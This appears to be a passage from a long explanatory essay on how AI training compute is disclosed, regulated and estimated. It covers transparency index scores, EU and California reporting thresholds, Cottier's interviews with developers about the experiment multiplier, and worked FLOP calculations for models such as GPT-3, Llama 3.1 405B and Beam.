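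The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how common this has become. Each company can earn one point for each of 100 kinds of information about its flagship model. In the 2025 edition, nine of the points concern compute:

- the compute of the final training run, and the total including research and development;
- how long the final run took, on what hardware, and who provided it;
- the energy, carbon and water that the final run used;
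- how the company divided its compute among teams.

A tenth point is for disclosing the cost of building the model. A company that earned all ten would have disclosed most of the figures that Cottier and Epoch AI have to estimate.

The average total score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and then fell to 40.69 in 2025. (The last figure is 41 in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's web page, and 40 in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a small example of what copying does to a number.)

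The drop overstates how much companies changed. Wan and colleagues kept only 9 of the 100 indicators unchanged, added 55 new ones and made several others stricter. Companies also cooperated less, and the share of those contacted that wrote a report for the index fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Many companies had used their 2024 reports to publish information for the first time, including FLOP counts and hardware.

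Even so, the results on compute are poor. Of the 34 points for what goes into a model, which include compute and training data, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most 3, while Mistral and Midjourney earned none. IBM earned all 34. The only one of these points that a large majority of companies earned was for naming their compute provider, which is easy to disclose and which 9 of the 13 did. OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Mistral, Midjourney and xAI earned no points for basic facts about the model itself, such as its size. If a company withholds both the hardware and the number of parameters, researchers can't use either of the two standard ways to calculate compute.

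A company that rents its chips can also earn the point for energy use without giving a figure, if it states that it lacks the figure and names the cloud provider that has it. A researcher who needs a figure therefore has to open the company's report, because the score does not show whether the report contains one.

Some companies now disclose less than they used to. AI21 Labs reported 6.00 × 10^23 FLOP for its flagship model in 2024, as well as its energy use and carbon emissions, but reported none of these in 2025. Meta published OPT-175B's logbook in 2022, but according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, it released no technical report for Llama 4, its flagship in the 2025 index. British lawmakers questioned Google's delay in releasing the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5.

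When developers do publish documents about their models, these mostly cover subjects other than training compute. OpenAI's system card for o3 and Anthropic's for Claude 4, both from 2025, deal mainly with safety tests and give no training compute. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro lists the company's own TPU chips as the hardware, but not how many were used or for how long.

### What the law makes developers report

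The EU AI Act requires developers to record some of the figures they no longer publish. Since August 2025, companies that offer a new general-purpose AI model have had to keep technical documentation that includes the computation, time and energy used in training, though they may estimate the energy. Developers of openly released models are exempt unless the model poses "systemic risk". The European Commission's AI Office and national regulators can require a company to hand over the documentation, but they must keep it confidential.

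Two training compute thresholds determine a company's duties under the EU AI Act. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat training compute above 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose if it can generate text, images or video. Above 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and the company must notify the Commission.

The guidelines also explain how to estimate compute. A company may start from its hardware or count operations, as outside researchers do, but it knows the actual inputs. Its estimate should be accurate to within 30%. The legal total differs from the figure in most databases. Under the Act's preamble, it includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data and to fine-tune the model, so it can be well above the compute of the final training run.

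Little of the information collected under the EU AI Act reaches the public. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. Readers could infer that a listed model probably took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, but not how much more. Companies must also publish a summary of the content they trained on, but the Commission's template requires only broad ranges for the quantity of data. Companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice scored slightly higher on the 2025 transparency index, mostly because they disclosed more about how people may use their models.

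California's act requires developers to publish a report with each new model above its threshold of 10^26 FLOP, covering matters such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. The report does not have to state the training compute, but its publication is evidence that the model crossed the threshold, or that its developer thought it might have. An estimator can therefore use 10^26 FLOP as a rough lower bound.

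## What do interviews with developers and policy researchers add?

Papers, logbooks and press releases mostly describe the finished model. They seldom explain why the developer began the project, who did most of the work, what held the team back, or how much compute it used on unpublished experiments. In 2022 Cottier asked people about these things, some in conversation and others in writing.

Four of the people Cottier names had worked on models in his case studies. Sid Black and Stella Biderman led the GPT-NeoX-20B project at EleutherAI. Stas Bekman of Hugging Face worked on BLOOM, and Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind, was the last author of the Gopher paper. Iulia Turc had worked with language models as a software engineer at Google. Cottier also quotes an unnamed researcher at an industry lab and Lennart Heim, who studied compute for AI policy at Epoch AI and gave him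 the factor-of-two rule he used for his compute intervals. None of the named people told him how OpenAI had built GPT-3.

### Who did the work, and why

*GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) names 17 authors and lists who worked on each part of the project. Biderman appears under six headings and Black under five, so a researcher counting headings would conclude that they had contributed about equally. Black told Cottier that he had made most of the contributions, that Biderman had contributed less than half as much, and that the others had done progressively less. Biderman confirmed this.

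The gap between the published and interview figures is even wider for BLOOM. Linåker, Ding and colleagues (2025) report in *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* that more than 1,000 people from 66 nations contributed to the project. Bekman told Cottier that the modelling group probably had a few dozen core contributors and that the engineering group had "just a few people", probably three. Anyone estimating what it takes to train such a model needs Bekman's numbers, which Cottier could hardly have got from an author list.

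Black also said that EleutherAI had paid nothing for the compute. The cloud company CoreWeave supplied it free, partly to test its new hardware. A cost figure for GPT-NeoX-20B is therefore an estimate of what the compute would have cost a paying customer.

The interviews mostly qualified what Cottier had read about developers' motives. DeepMind's researchers wrote in the Gopher paper that GPT-3 had inspired them, which could suggest that GPT-3 started the project. Irving told Cottier that DeepMind had begun scaling up language models soon after he joined in October 2019, months before the GPT-3 paper, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Cottier's best guess is that GPT-3 brought forward the work of both DeepMind and Google by six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. The wide interval is appropriate because we can learn the direction of an effect from a remark like Irving's,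 but little about its size.

Cottier relied more heavily on Turc. She told him that labs like Google clearly had the resources to build something like GPT-3 before OpenAI did, but that she didn't know whether it would have been a priority. Cottier's own inference, which may be right, is that Google was late mainly because its researchers found scaling uninteresting.

In one case Cottier stated exactly how much weight he gave an interview, which makes its effect easier to remove than in most of his other uses of testimony. To estimate how far ahead of expectations GPT-3 had arrived, he combined three figures. Two came from trends in training compute and put the model 25 months and 2 months early. The third came from a researcher who had trained language models at an AI safety lab, and who said GPT-3 had probably pushed other labs in its direction about a year earlier than they would otherwise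 have gone. Cottier acknowledged that this wasn't a direct claim about expectations and gave it a weight of 20%, against 30% and 50% for the others. The weighted average is 0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12, or about 11 months. Without the interview it would have been 10.6, so leaving out the remark barely changes the estimate.

Some answers were useful mainly as leads. Cottier asked Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI security, whether hackers had ever stolen a model. Ladish gave one example, a theft by phishing at Microsoft. Cottier then found an article reporting that it had been a security exercise in which no outsider obtained anything.

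For GPT-3, Cottier had to rely on an interview from another study. Shevlane's *Artefacts of Intelligence* drew on 42 interviews to examine how AI researchers share their work. A senior member of OpenAI told Shevlane that the company had delayed the GPT-3 paper by "months". This supports Cottier's estimate of a four-month delay, but "months" is too vague to confirm the exact figure.

### How much compute goes into experiments

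Developers rarely publish the experiment multiplier, K, which is the compute of the whole project divided by the compute of the final training run. Cottier defined it to cover the experiments, tests and failed runs before the final run, as well as the evaluation after it.

Cottier's main evidence was one answer from the unnamed industry researcher. In his paraphrase, the researcher would not have been shocked if a team learning to build such a model from scratch had used ten times as much compute on preliminary work as on the final run. The researcher thought it might have been less, but that the split between preliminary work and the final run was "almost certainly at least" 50-50.

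An even split means K = 2, and Cottier made that his lower bound, since he was estimating costs for OpenAI and Meta, which he expected to be nearer the efficient end. For the upper bound he took a point roughly halfway between 2 and 10 on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios. The halfway point is the square root of 2 × 10, or about 4.5, which he rounded to 5. He chose the central value on the same scale, and the square root of 2 × 5 is about 3.2, which gives his 3. The result is K = 3 with a 90% interval of 2 to 5. (Ten times as much on top of the final run is strictly K = 11, but the upper bound would still round to 5.)

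Nearly all the uncertainty lies in the choice of bounds. Changing the lower bound from 2 to 1.5 would reduce the central value only to 2.7. Taking the researcher's worst case at face value would make the upper bound 11 and raise the central value to 4.7. Cottier said he chose 5 as the upper bound by intuition.

Cottier had one documented case for comparison. Black and colleagues report 1,830 hours of training for GPT-NeoX-20B and the equivalent of another 920 hours for "scaling, testing, and evaluation". The additional hours are a third of the total and make K 2,750 / 1,830, or 1.5, which is outside Cottier's interval. He described all of them as preliminary work, but some were for evaluation and may have come after the final run, so the share of compute used before that run was probably less than a third.

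Cottier asked Biderman about this, and she called the case exceptional. The team had already trained several models of 1 to 4 billion parameters and one of 6 billion, so it largely knew what it was doing. K would be higher if EleutherAI had counted those models as preliminary work. The team had also talked at length with researchers at other labs. Even so, it hadn't tested as much as it should have, because it couldn't use as much compute for testing as for training. Biderman said they took their best guess and "probably got a bit lucky".

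The paper supports what Biderman said about luck. Black and colleagues write that they couldn't try out a range of training settings at full size, so they interpolated between those OpenAI had published for GPT-3. They noticed a mistake in their code only when they were too far into the run to restart. Later tests on small models suggested that the mistake had made no difference.

Her answer also changes how to interpret K. Cottier treated a low K as a sign of skill, and in his model of budgets and talent he assumed K = 2 for a leading lab, 4 for a startup with experienced engineers, and 5 for four people with two years of full-time experience between them. Two people did most of the work on GPT-NeoX-20B, and K was 1.5. But a team short of compute will have a low K whether or not it is skilled, because it has no compute left for tests. Some of these teams will fail without publishing their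 hours, so the published values of K are probably too low.

For OPT, Meta's replication of GPT-3, a footnote in the paper doubles the carbon total, which suggests a K of about 2. Both documented figures are therefore at or below the bottom of Cottier's interval. But EleutherAI and Meta were following a published recipe that OpenAI had to find for itself, so a higher K for GPT-3 is plausible. The only direct evidence for GPT-3 is the unnamed researcher's guess.

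An interviewer will get a better answer by asking a developer to add up the hours in a job log than by asking for an impression. The software that schedules jobs on a cluster usually keeps such a log. In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) tallied the training jobs in one research project over about 172 days. The jobs ran for 52 hours on average, and the shortest lasted three minutes, which indicated a crash. The paper estimates that adapting the model to a new dataset alone took 24 jobs. The method carries over to large models, but this ratio doesn't, because nobody could afford 24 full-size runs of GPT-3.

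### Was EleutherAI short of compute?

Black told Cottier that the GPT-NeoX team was limited more by compute than by talent. Cottier inferred from this, with 65% confidence, that the team could have replicated GPT-3 by February 2022 if it had had enough compute, though he noted that people tend to underestimate such a task before they have done it. He used this inference to put the smallest plausible team for a replication at four people. Black's remark fits Cottier's broader conclusion that access to compute was the largest obstacle to building GPT-3-like models, followed by expertise.

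When he published this on LessWrong, an online forum, a commenter called cfoster0 disagreed, writing that EleutherAI had enough compute and stopped at 20 billion parameters partly to avoid racing. The commenter was probably also an insider, because the same username appears in chat messages reproduced in EleutherAI's (2021) history of its first year.

If cfoster0 is right, GPT-NeoX-20B is poor evidence that compute limits who can build such models, because EleutherAI had chosen to stop. The group's public accounts allow a partial check. In January 2021 it announced that CoreWeave would provide the GPUs to train "a GPT-3-scale language model". By July its code could handle 175 billion parameters, and it was waiting for hardware during a global GPU shortage.

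The cluster that eventually arrived had 96 A100 chips, and Black and colleagues report that each sustained 117 trillion FLOP/s. At that speed, GPT-3's 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP would have taken about 320 days without interruption, compared with 76 days for the model they trained. That cluster was too small to replicate GPT-3 in a reasonable time, though EleutherAI may have had enough compute on paper. Unless CoreWeave had many more chips to offer, Black's account is the better one for 2021.

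It is less clear why the group didn't go on to a larger model in 2022. In a second history, EleutherAI describes a long lull after the release, mainly because several leaders had left for other employers. It had been hard to keep volunteers whose work was teaching them skills that companies paid hundreds of thousands of dollars a year for. During the shortage, Connor Leahy had similarly told people asking for news that everyone had a day job. So the team lacked time as well as compute, but Cottier's measure of talent counts knowledge and experience, not time.

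A wish to avoid racing is also plausible. Black and colleagues discuss the danger of speeding up research on more capable models, though they do so to explain why releasing theirs was acceptable. The group's aims are consistent with either explanation. Black told Cottier that replicating GPT-3 was its founding goal, and *EleutherAI* (2022), a paper about the collective, gives the same goal. In the 2021 history, members wrote that building an open GPT-3 was "never our final ambition" and that they wanted large models to study them. With that aim, they could well have settled for 20 billion parameters, particularly as other developers began to release bigger models.

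Nobody can now test what the team would have done with a thousand GPUs. Cottier's 65% seems about right as the probability that it could have replicated GPT-3, but whether it would have tried is a separate question.

### How far to trust the answers

Most of the answers Cottier received also reflect well on the respondent's side. Irving said DeepMind started before GPT-3 appeared, and Turc said Google could have done it first. Black described a team that had the skill but lacked the chips, and cfoster0 said their team had the chips but showed restraint. Any of these accounts may be true, and people who join a project usually believe in it. Still, an unflattering admission deserves more weight, which is a reason to take Biderman's use of the word "lucky" seriously.

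Memory is a smaller problem here because most of the events were recent, but numbers are the first thing people misremember. EleutherAI's second history gives the length of the GPT-NeoX-20B run as 400 billion tokens, while the paper reports 150,000 steps of about 3.15 million tokens each, or 472 billion in total. If insiders can be 15% out in writing, with the paper available to them, a figure from conversation needs a margin of error at least that large.

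Cottier also paraphrased several of his sources, and he marked where he did so. This hardly matters for motives, but it matters for the multiplier, because the lower bound of 2 depends on the words "almost certainly at least", and a reader can't be sure who chose them. His notes on Biderman's and Black's answers are available only on request, so readers can check them only if he still has them and is willing to share them.

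When interviewees are anonymous, readers may be unable to tell whether two estimates come from the same person. Cottier describes one unnamed source as a researcher at an industry lab and another as someone who had trained language models at an AI safety lab. If they are the same person, two of his estimates share a source. Consistent labels such as "Researcher A" would have settled this without identifying anyone.

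A second source helps only if that person knows the facts independently. Biderman was in a position to know how the work had been divided, and the paper's limited information is consistent with her account and Black's, since it calls Black the "lead developer" and Biderman the "lead scientist". But the two ran the project together and had probably discussed how the work was divided. For the multiplier, Cottier had no second source, only a developer's explanation of why the one measured case should not count.

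Secrecy is the main limit on interviews. The developers who spoke freely about their projects were mostly those who had already published a lot. An interviewee from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that publishes its models, told Linåker and colleagues that methods for training models remain "a very closely guarded secret". The interviewee also said that informal chats, even on the record, were fairly easy to arrange, so asking is still worthwhile, but the answers will usually be about general practice rather than a particular company's model.

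### What a formal interview study does differently

Linåker and colleagues interviewed 17 developers from 14 projects, including EleutherAI and BLOOM, about how and why people collaborate on openly released language models and how they organise the work. They did not set out to collect compute figures, but their procedure is a useful contrast with Cottier's.

The researchers searched Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, for text-generating models whose base model other people had adapted more than 100 times, and kept the 250 with the most downloads. They sorted these by the type of organisation behind them, and a second researcher confirmed each classification. Only six of the 17 interviewees came from this list. The researchers noticed that it contained no community-run projects, and they chose the other eleven from their own knowledge of the field. Some of the recruiting went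 through personal networks, as Cottier's seems to have done, but here readers can see how many interviewees came from the list and how many the researchers chose themselves.

Each interview lasted 30 to 60 minutes and followed a prepared guide, with room for other questions. Interviewees gave consent beforehand, and the researchers recorded and transcribed the interviews. One researcher then coded each transcript, labelling passages by subject so that they could be compared, and a second reviewed the labels. After ten interviews, no new broad themes were appearing. The team did seven more to widen the range of projects and stopped when those added no new broad themes either.

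This is much more careful than Cottier's approach, but part of it would not have helped him. Hearing the same themes repeatedly is a good reason to stop asking about motives, but it is weak evidence for a number such as K, which differs from project to project and which people may repeat because they heard it from one another. Twelve of the 14 projects had only one interviewee, so the study could not check those accounts against a second one either. Coding a dozen short exchanges would also have taken Cottier days for little gain.

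The changes suggested by standard advice on interviewing experts are mostly easy to make, starting with defining the quantity. If Cottier had asked several developers what share of a project's chip-hours went into the final run, and said whether to count evaluation, crashed runs and earlier small models, their answers would have been comparable. As it was, the researcher's guess and EleutherAI's hours may cover different things.

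Researchers who collect numerical judgements from experts usually ask for a low and a high value before a best guess, because people otherwise stay close to the first number mentioned. They also question each expert separately before showing anyone the others' answers. Cottier had to build an interval for K from one person's remark and his own intuition. Ranges collected this way from five experts would have shown how far they disagree.

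A careful interviewer also asks how the person knows. Bekman had worked on BLOOM, whereas Black, who suggested to Cottier that Bekman was its main driver, had not led the project. Sending each person the sentence that will appear under their name catches misunderstandings, and might have prompted Black to say whether he meant compute that had already been obtained or had only been offered.

Cottier did not publish how many people he approached, how many declined or how many never replied. For example, readers would treat the estimate for GPT-3 differently if they knew that OpenAI's staff had refused to discuss K than if they thought nobody had asked them.

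## How is training compute calculated when the developer does not report it?

An outside researcher can either calculate the arithmetic that training requires from the numbers of parameters and tokens, or work out how much arithmetic the developer's chips did. Epoch AI prefers the first method when a developer has published enough information, because the second depends on the chips' utilisation, which developers seldom publish, so the estimator has to assume a value.

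### Counting operations

Training a dense language model takes about 6 × parameters × tokens floating-point operations (FLOP), or 6 FLOP per parameter for each token. Nearly every parameter is a weight, a number by which a layer multiplies one of its inputs before adding the product to a running total. That multiplication and addition make 2 FLOP for the forward pass. In the backward pass, the chip calculates how the prediction error would change if the weight changed, to determine how to adjust the weight, and how the error would change if the input changed, which the previous layer needs for its own adjustments. Each calculation takes another multiplication and addition per weight, so the backward pass takes 4 FLOP.

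Adjusting the weight takes a few more operations, but the training software does this only once per step, after the model has processed a large batch of tokens. Each step in training GPT-NeoX-20B covered about 3.15 million tokens, so these operations add a negligible amount to the total compute.

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and needs 6 × 175 billion = 1.05 × 10^12 FLOP per token. OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, for a total of 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP in a table.

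Parameter count alone is a poor guide to compute, as the same table shows. DeepMind's Gopher has 280 billion parameters and its Chinchilla only 70 billion, but DeepMind trained Gopher on 325 billion tokens and Chinchilla on 1.34 trillion. Their compute totals are nearly equal, at 5.46 × 10^23 and 5.63 × 10^23 FLOP. Developers have since trained models on far more tokens per parameter. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B has 8 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, for which the formula gives 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, according to *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data. That is more than five times GPT-3's compute, although Qwen3-8B has less than a twentieth as many parameters.

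The formula leaves out some arithmetic and counts some that the chip doesn't perform. A model's input embedding is a table in which the chip looks up a list of numbers for each token, so its parameters take almost no arithmetic. Counting them can make the estimate much too high for a small model. Epoch AI counts the operations layer by layer for the translation model in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and gets 6.97 × 10^18 FLOP. The formula, applied to all 213 million parameters and 7.5 billion tokens, gives 9.6 × 10^18, which is 38% too high. Without the 62 million parameters that Epoch AI assigns to embeddings, it gives 6.8 × 10^18. In GPT-3 the embedding holds well under 1% of the parameters, so this correction is unnecessary.

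The formula leaves out some of the arithmetic in the attention layers, where the model compares each token with others in the same passage. For this comparison, the chip multiplies numbers computed from one token by numbers computed from another, so the amount of arithmetic depends on the length of the passage and not on the number of parameters. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) gives the usual correction, which adds 12 × layers × attention heads × head size × passage length to the FLOP per token. For Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on passages of 8,192 tokens, this adds about 8%. NVIDIA's full count for the same model is 9% above 6 × parameters.

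### Multiplying chips by time

The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, by their peak speed and by their utilisation. Epoch AI's worked example is ImageGPT, a model that OpenAI built in 2020 to generate images one pixel at a time. OpenAI reported that training the large version took roughly 2,500 V100-days, meaning 2,500 days of work for a single V100 chip. It did not report the number format, so Epoch AI assumed that a large company in 2020 would have used 16-bit numbers, for which the V100's peak speed is 125 trillion FLOP/s. It also assumed 30% utilisation. The calculation is

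2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 125 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

At 50% utilisation, the estimate would be 1.35 × 10^22 FLOP. Both utilisation rates are within the range that Epoch AI considers typical, but the choice between them changes the estimate by two thirds.

It is easy to take the wrong peak speed from a chip's specification sheet. Chip makers often advertise the speed for sparse calculations, in which the chip skips numbers that are zero, but ordinary training does not use this feature. For a rack of 72 GB200 chips, NVIDIA specifies 360 × 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit formats, or 5,000 trillion FLOP/s per chip, and the dense speed is half of that. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) therefore uses 2,500 trillion FLOP/s per chip. Using the sparse speed instead would double the estimate of the model's training compute.

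The peak speed and the utilisation also have to be for the same number format. NVIDIA tested Llama 3.1 405B on 576 H100 chips and measured 55% utilisation with 16-bit numbers and 44% with 8-bit numbers. The 8-bit run was still 59% faster, because the H100's peak speed is 1,979 trillion FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers and 989 trillion with 16-bit numbers. Multiplying 44% by the 16-bit peak would give half the true speed of the 8-bit run.

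### What a utilisation figure includes

Black and colleagues reported a speed of 117 trillion FLOP/s per chip for GPT-NeoX-20B, which is 37.5% of the A100's peak of 312 trillion. Even with this figure, estimates of the model's training compute differ. Running 96 chips for 1,830 hours at that speed gives 7.4 × 10^22 FLOP. Counting operations for 20 billion parameters and 472 billion tokens gives 5.7 × 10^22, which implies an average utilisation of 29%. Cottier's figure of 9.3 × 10^22 is higher than either.

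The gap may exist because the chips repeated the forward pass to save memory, as Meta's may have done for OPT-175B. That would mean 8 FLOP per parameter per token instead of 6. If the 117 trillion includes these repeats, the useful part is three quarters of it, or 28% of the peak, which is very close to what the token count implies. Time lost during the run would have a similar effect, and the two explanations are hard to tell apart from outside.

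Google's two utilisation figures for PaLM also differ because of repeated work, which the 57.8% figure includes and the 46.2% figure leaves out. Their ratio is 1.25. It would be 1.33 if Google's chips had repeated the entire forward pass, so they were probably repeating most of it.

### Llama 3.1 405B, calculated both ways

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is a good test because Meta published the inputs for both methods. Meta's paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens and training compute of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The formula gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.79 × 10^25. The match is so close that Meta presumably used the same formula, in which case the reported total tells us nothing that the parameters and tokens didn't. The hardware is a separate source of evidence. Meta's model card gives 30.84 million hours on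 H100 chips for the 405B version. At the 16-bit peak those hours could have produced

30.84 million × 3,600 seconds × 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s = 1.10 × 10^26 FLOP.

Dividing 3.8 × 10^25 by this gives an implied utilisation of about 35%.

The paper reports utilisation of 38–43% while the run was under way, depending on the number of chips and the length of the passages. Part of the difference arises because Google's definition of utilisation, which Meta's researchers cite, includes attention, whereas 6 × parameters does not. Adding NVIDIA's 9% to the compute raises the implied utilisation to 38%. The remaining gap is small enough that restarts and other lost time could explain it. The chip-hours might also include some fine-tuning, since the model card describes them only as the time required to train each model.

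This agreement rules out large errors in the token count, especially a large undercount. If Meta had trained on twice as many tokens, the chips would have averaged about 70% of their peak speed, well above the 54–55% that NVIDIA measured in a benchmark on up to 2,304 chips. Half as many tokens would imply an average of 17%, which is possible in general but hard to reconcile with the speeds in Meta's paper. The comparison would not reveal a smaller error, such as 20%.

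Without the token count, an estimator who assumed 40% utilization would have got 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, only 16% above Meta's figure. The hardware method works well for a dense model trained on well-documented chips.

### Where the simple formula goes wrong

Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. For these models, the formula uses the number of parameters active for each token rather than the total. Beam, the first openly released model from the AI company Reflection, has 256 experts per layer and uses eight of them for each token. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), it has 501.3 billion parameters in total, of which 23.4 billion are active.

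Reflection trained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens, so the correct calculation is 6 × 23.4 billion active parameters × 23.8 trillion tokens = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using total parameters would give 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 21 times too high and well above the European threshold of 10^25.

Beam also shows that the size of a text collection can differ from the length of a training run. Reflection collected 13.7 trillion unique tokens and trained on them 1.73 times on average. The model went through the computer code 2.3 times but through only about 70% of the non-English web pages. An estimate based on the 13.7 trillion unique tokens would be 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 42% too low.

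The hardware method can be just as inaccurate for such a model. Reflection used 6,144 GB300 chips for 21.9 days, and at the chip's dense 16-bit peak of 2,250 trillion FLOP/s they could have done 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP. An estimator who assumed 40% utilisation, the middle of Epoch AI's typical range, would get 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which is about three times the result from counting and right at the European threshold.

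Reflection's measurements explain the difference. Utilisation was 21% when the run was going smoothly but averaged 18% over all the steps, because the run recovered from 103 interruptions and the chips took a median of 34 minutes after each one to get back to 90% of their normal speed. Only 77% of the 21.9 days went into steps that contributed to the final model, and Reflection used the cluster for something else for 1.7 days. Multiplying 2.6 × 10^25 by 0.18 and 0.77 gives 3.6 × 10^24, within 9% of the count.

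A utilisation figure measured on a running job is therefore too high for an estimate based only on how many chips the developer used and for how long. The right-hand column below gives the figure that would make such an estimate correct, calculated by dividing the operation count by the number of operations the chips could have done at peak speed in that time.

| Model | Chip | While training | Over all chip time |
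|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | A100 | 37.5% | 29% |
| PaLM | TPU v4 | 46.2%, or 57.8% with repeated work | Not known |
| Llama 3.1 405B | H100 | 38–43% | 35% |
| Beam | GB300 | 21% | 13% |

Beam's figures are probably low because a mixture-of-experts model has to send tokens between the chips that hold different experts, and because chips' peak speeds have risen faster than the speed at which they exchange data. If so, the 30–50% range is becoming too high for the models developers now build, though one run is weak evidence for a new default.

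The formula also fails for image-recognition networks, because they slide small filters across the picture and apply the same weights at every position. The ResNet version that performs 11.4 billion multiply-adds per image has about 60 million parameters, so it uses each parameter about 190 times per image on average, and 6 × parameters × images would be about 190 times too low. The estimator has to add up the operations of each layer instead.

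Epoch AI publishes a list of formulas for calculating unreported training compute, but the one for convolutional layers contains an error. It squares the image's height and width instead of using each once and multiplying by the filter's area. ResNet's first layer applies 64 filters of 7 × 7 pixels to a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, moving two pixels at a time. This takes 2.4 × 10^8 FLOP, but the published formula gives 2.4 × 10^11.

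### Compute spent after pretraining

After pretraining, developers fine-tune a model on selected examples and increasingly continue with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, software or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for each stage. For fine-tuning, it is the usual 6 × parameters × tokens, with the tokens multiplied by the number of passes through the examples. If the developer pads short examples to a fixed length, the padding counts too, because the chips process it.

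Reinforcement learning takes more compute per token. The model first generates answers, called rollouts, which takes a forward pass, or 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Some methods also run the rollouts through an unchanged reference copy of the model, to keep the new version from drifting too far, which takes another 2. Training on the rollouts takes the usual 6. The total is 10 FLOP per parameter per rollout token, or 8 without the reference copy. Rollout tokens include the prompt, counted once for each answer.

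The compute used for reinforcement learning depends on how far the developer takes it. Shen and colleagues trained small models on chess games, then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, dividing compute between the two stages in many different ways. For a model with 20 million parameters, reinforcement learning's share of compute in the best-performing splits rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. Chess is very different from general language, but if large models behave similarly, a total that leaves out reinforcement learning will understate compute most for the biggest projects.

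For Beam, the two methods give very different results for how reinforcement learning compares with pretraining. Reflection ran reinforcement learning on about 10,500 chips for about four weeks, or 294,000 chip-days, more than twice the 135,000 of pretraining. The company reports over 100 million rollouts. If they averaged 50,000 tokens (assumed here for illustration) and Reflection used no reference copy, the formula gives 8 × 23.4 billion × 5 trillion = 9.4 × 10^23 FLOP, or 28% of pretraining. The rollouts would have to average nearly 180,000 tokens for reinforcement learning to match pretraining in FLOP.

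A training stage in which the model generates text can use many chip-hours but comparatively few FLOP, because the model generates one token after another and the chips spend much of that time waiting for data from memory. In one such stage, between four and five and a half chips were generating text at any time for every chip doing the training. Applying a pretraining utilisation to those hours would greatly overstate the compute. Utilisation also falls in the later stages of ordinary training. When Reflection taught Beam to handle longer texts, it fell to 13.7% on passages of 32,000 tokens and 7.7% on passages of 512,000.

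Epoch AI intends its main compute figure to cover all of this, including the compute of any finished model that the developer started from. If a university fine-tuned Llama 3.1 405B for a day, the resulting model's row would therefore show at least 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That figure measures what went into the model, but it would mislead someone who wants to know what the university could afford. Adding up the rows would also count Meta's training run again for every model that others have built on it.

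Epoch AI records later training stages in a separate column for fine-tuning compute. It treats a stage as fine-tuning if the developer describes it that way or if it clearly starts from an already pretrained model. Reinforcement learning meets the second condition. Beam's long-text stage is harder to classify because Reflection calls it "midtraining", and two careful people could record it differently. A developer's paper usually gives enough detail to calculate pretraining compute but much less about later stages, so a figure meant as a total may cover only pretraining. GPT-3's 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP covers nearly all of its training, while Beam's 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP does not, so a chart that plots both compares different quantities.

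### HyperClova: three figures and a rounded one

Cottier had conflicting figures for HyperClova's training compute and settled on 5 × 10^23 FLOP. The Akronomicon listed 5.4 × 10^22, the formula gave 6 × 204 billion parameters × 560 billion tokens = 6.85 × 10^23, and scaling up from a smaller version gave about 6 × 10^23. He described his entry as a conservative rounding.

The Akronomicon's figure is the easiest to dismiss because it implies that Naver trained the model on only 44 billion tokens. *What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2021) reports training a HyperClova model of 82 billion parameters on 150 billion tokens, which takes 7.4 × 10^22 FLOP. If the Akronomicon's figure were right, the largest model in the family would have used less compute than one less than half its size. This is possible, since Huawei and its partners trained the similarly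 large PanGu-α on about 40 billion tokens, but that project looked unfinished.

The other two estimates do not support each other, because both use the same parameter count and the same 560 billion tokens. Kim and colleagues trained the 82-billion-parameter model on 1,024 A100 chips in 13.4 days, which implies a utilisation of 20%. Multiplying that time by 204/82 for the parameters and 560/150 for the tokens gives about 125 days on the same machine. At 20% utilisation, this is 6.85 × 10^23 FLOP, the same as the formula gives. The slightly lower 6 × 10^23 must come from a lower assumed utilisation or from rounding. If the 560 billion is wrong, both estimates are wrong by the same factor.

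The figure of 560 billion tokens for HyperClova's training run is probably wrong, or at least it measures something else. Naver's press release says that the company "tokenized 560 billion sequences of Korean language data" to develop the model, but doesn't give the length of the training run. In the HyperClova paper, 561 billion tokens is the size of the text collection, from which the researchers sampled at random. They trained the models they compared on 150 billion tokens, and continued training the 39- and 82-billion-parameter versions to 300 billion for use in a product. Cottier wrote that he had not had time to study the paper.

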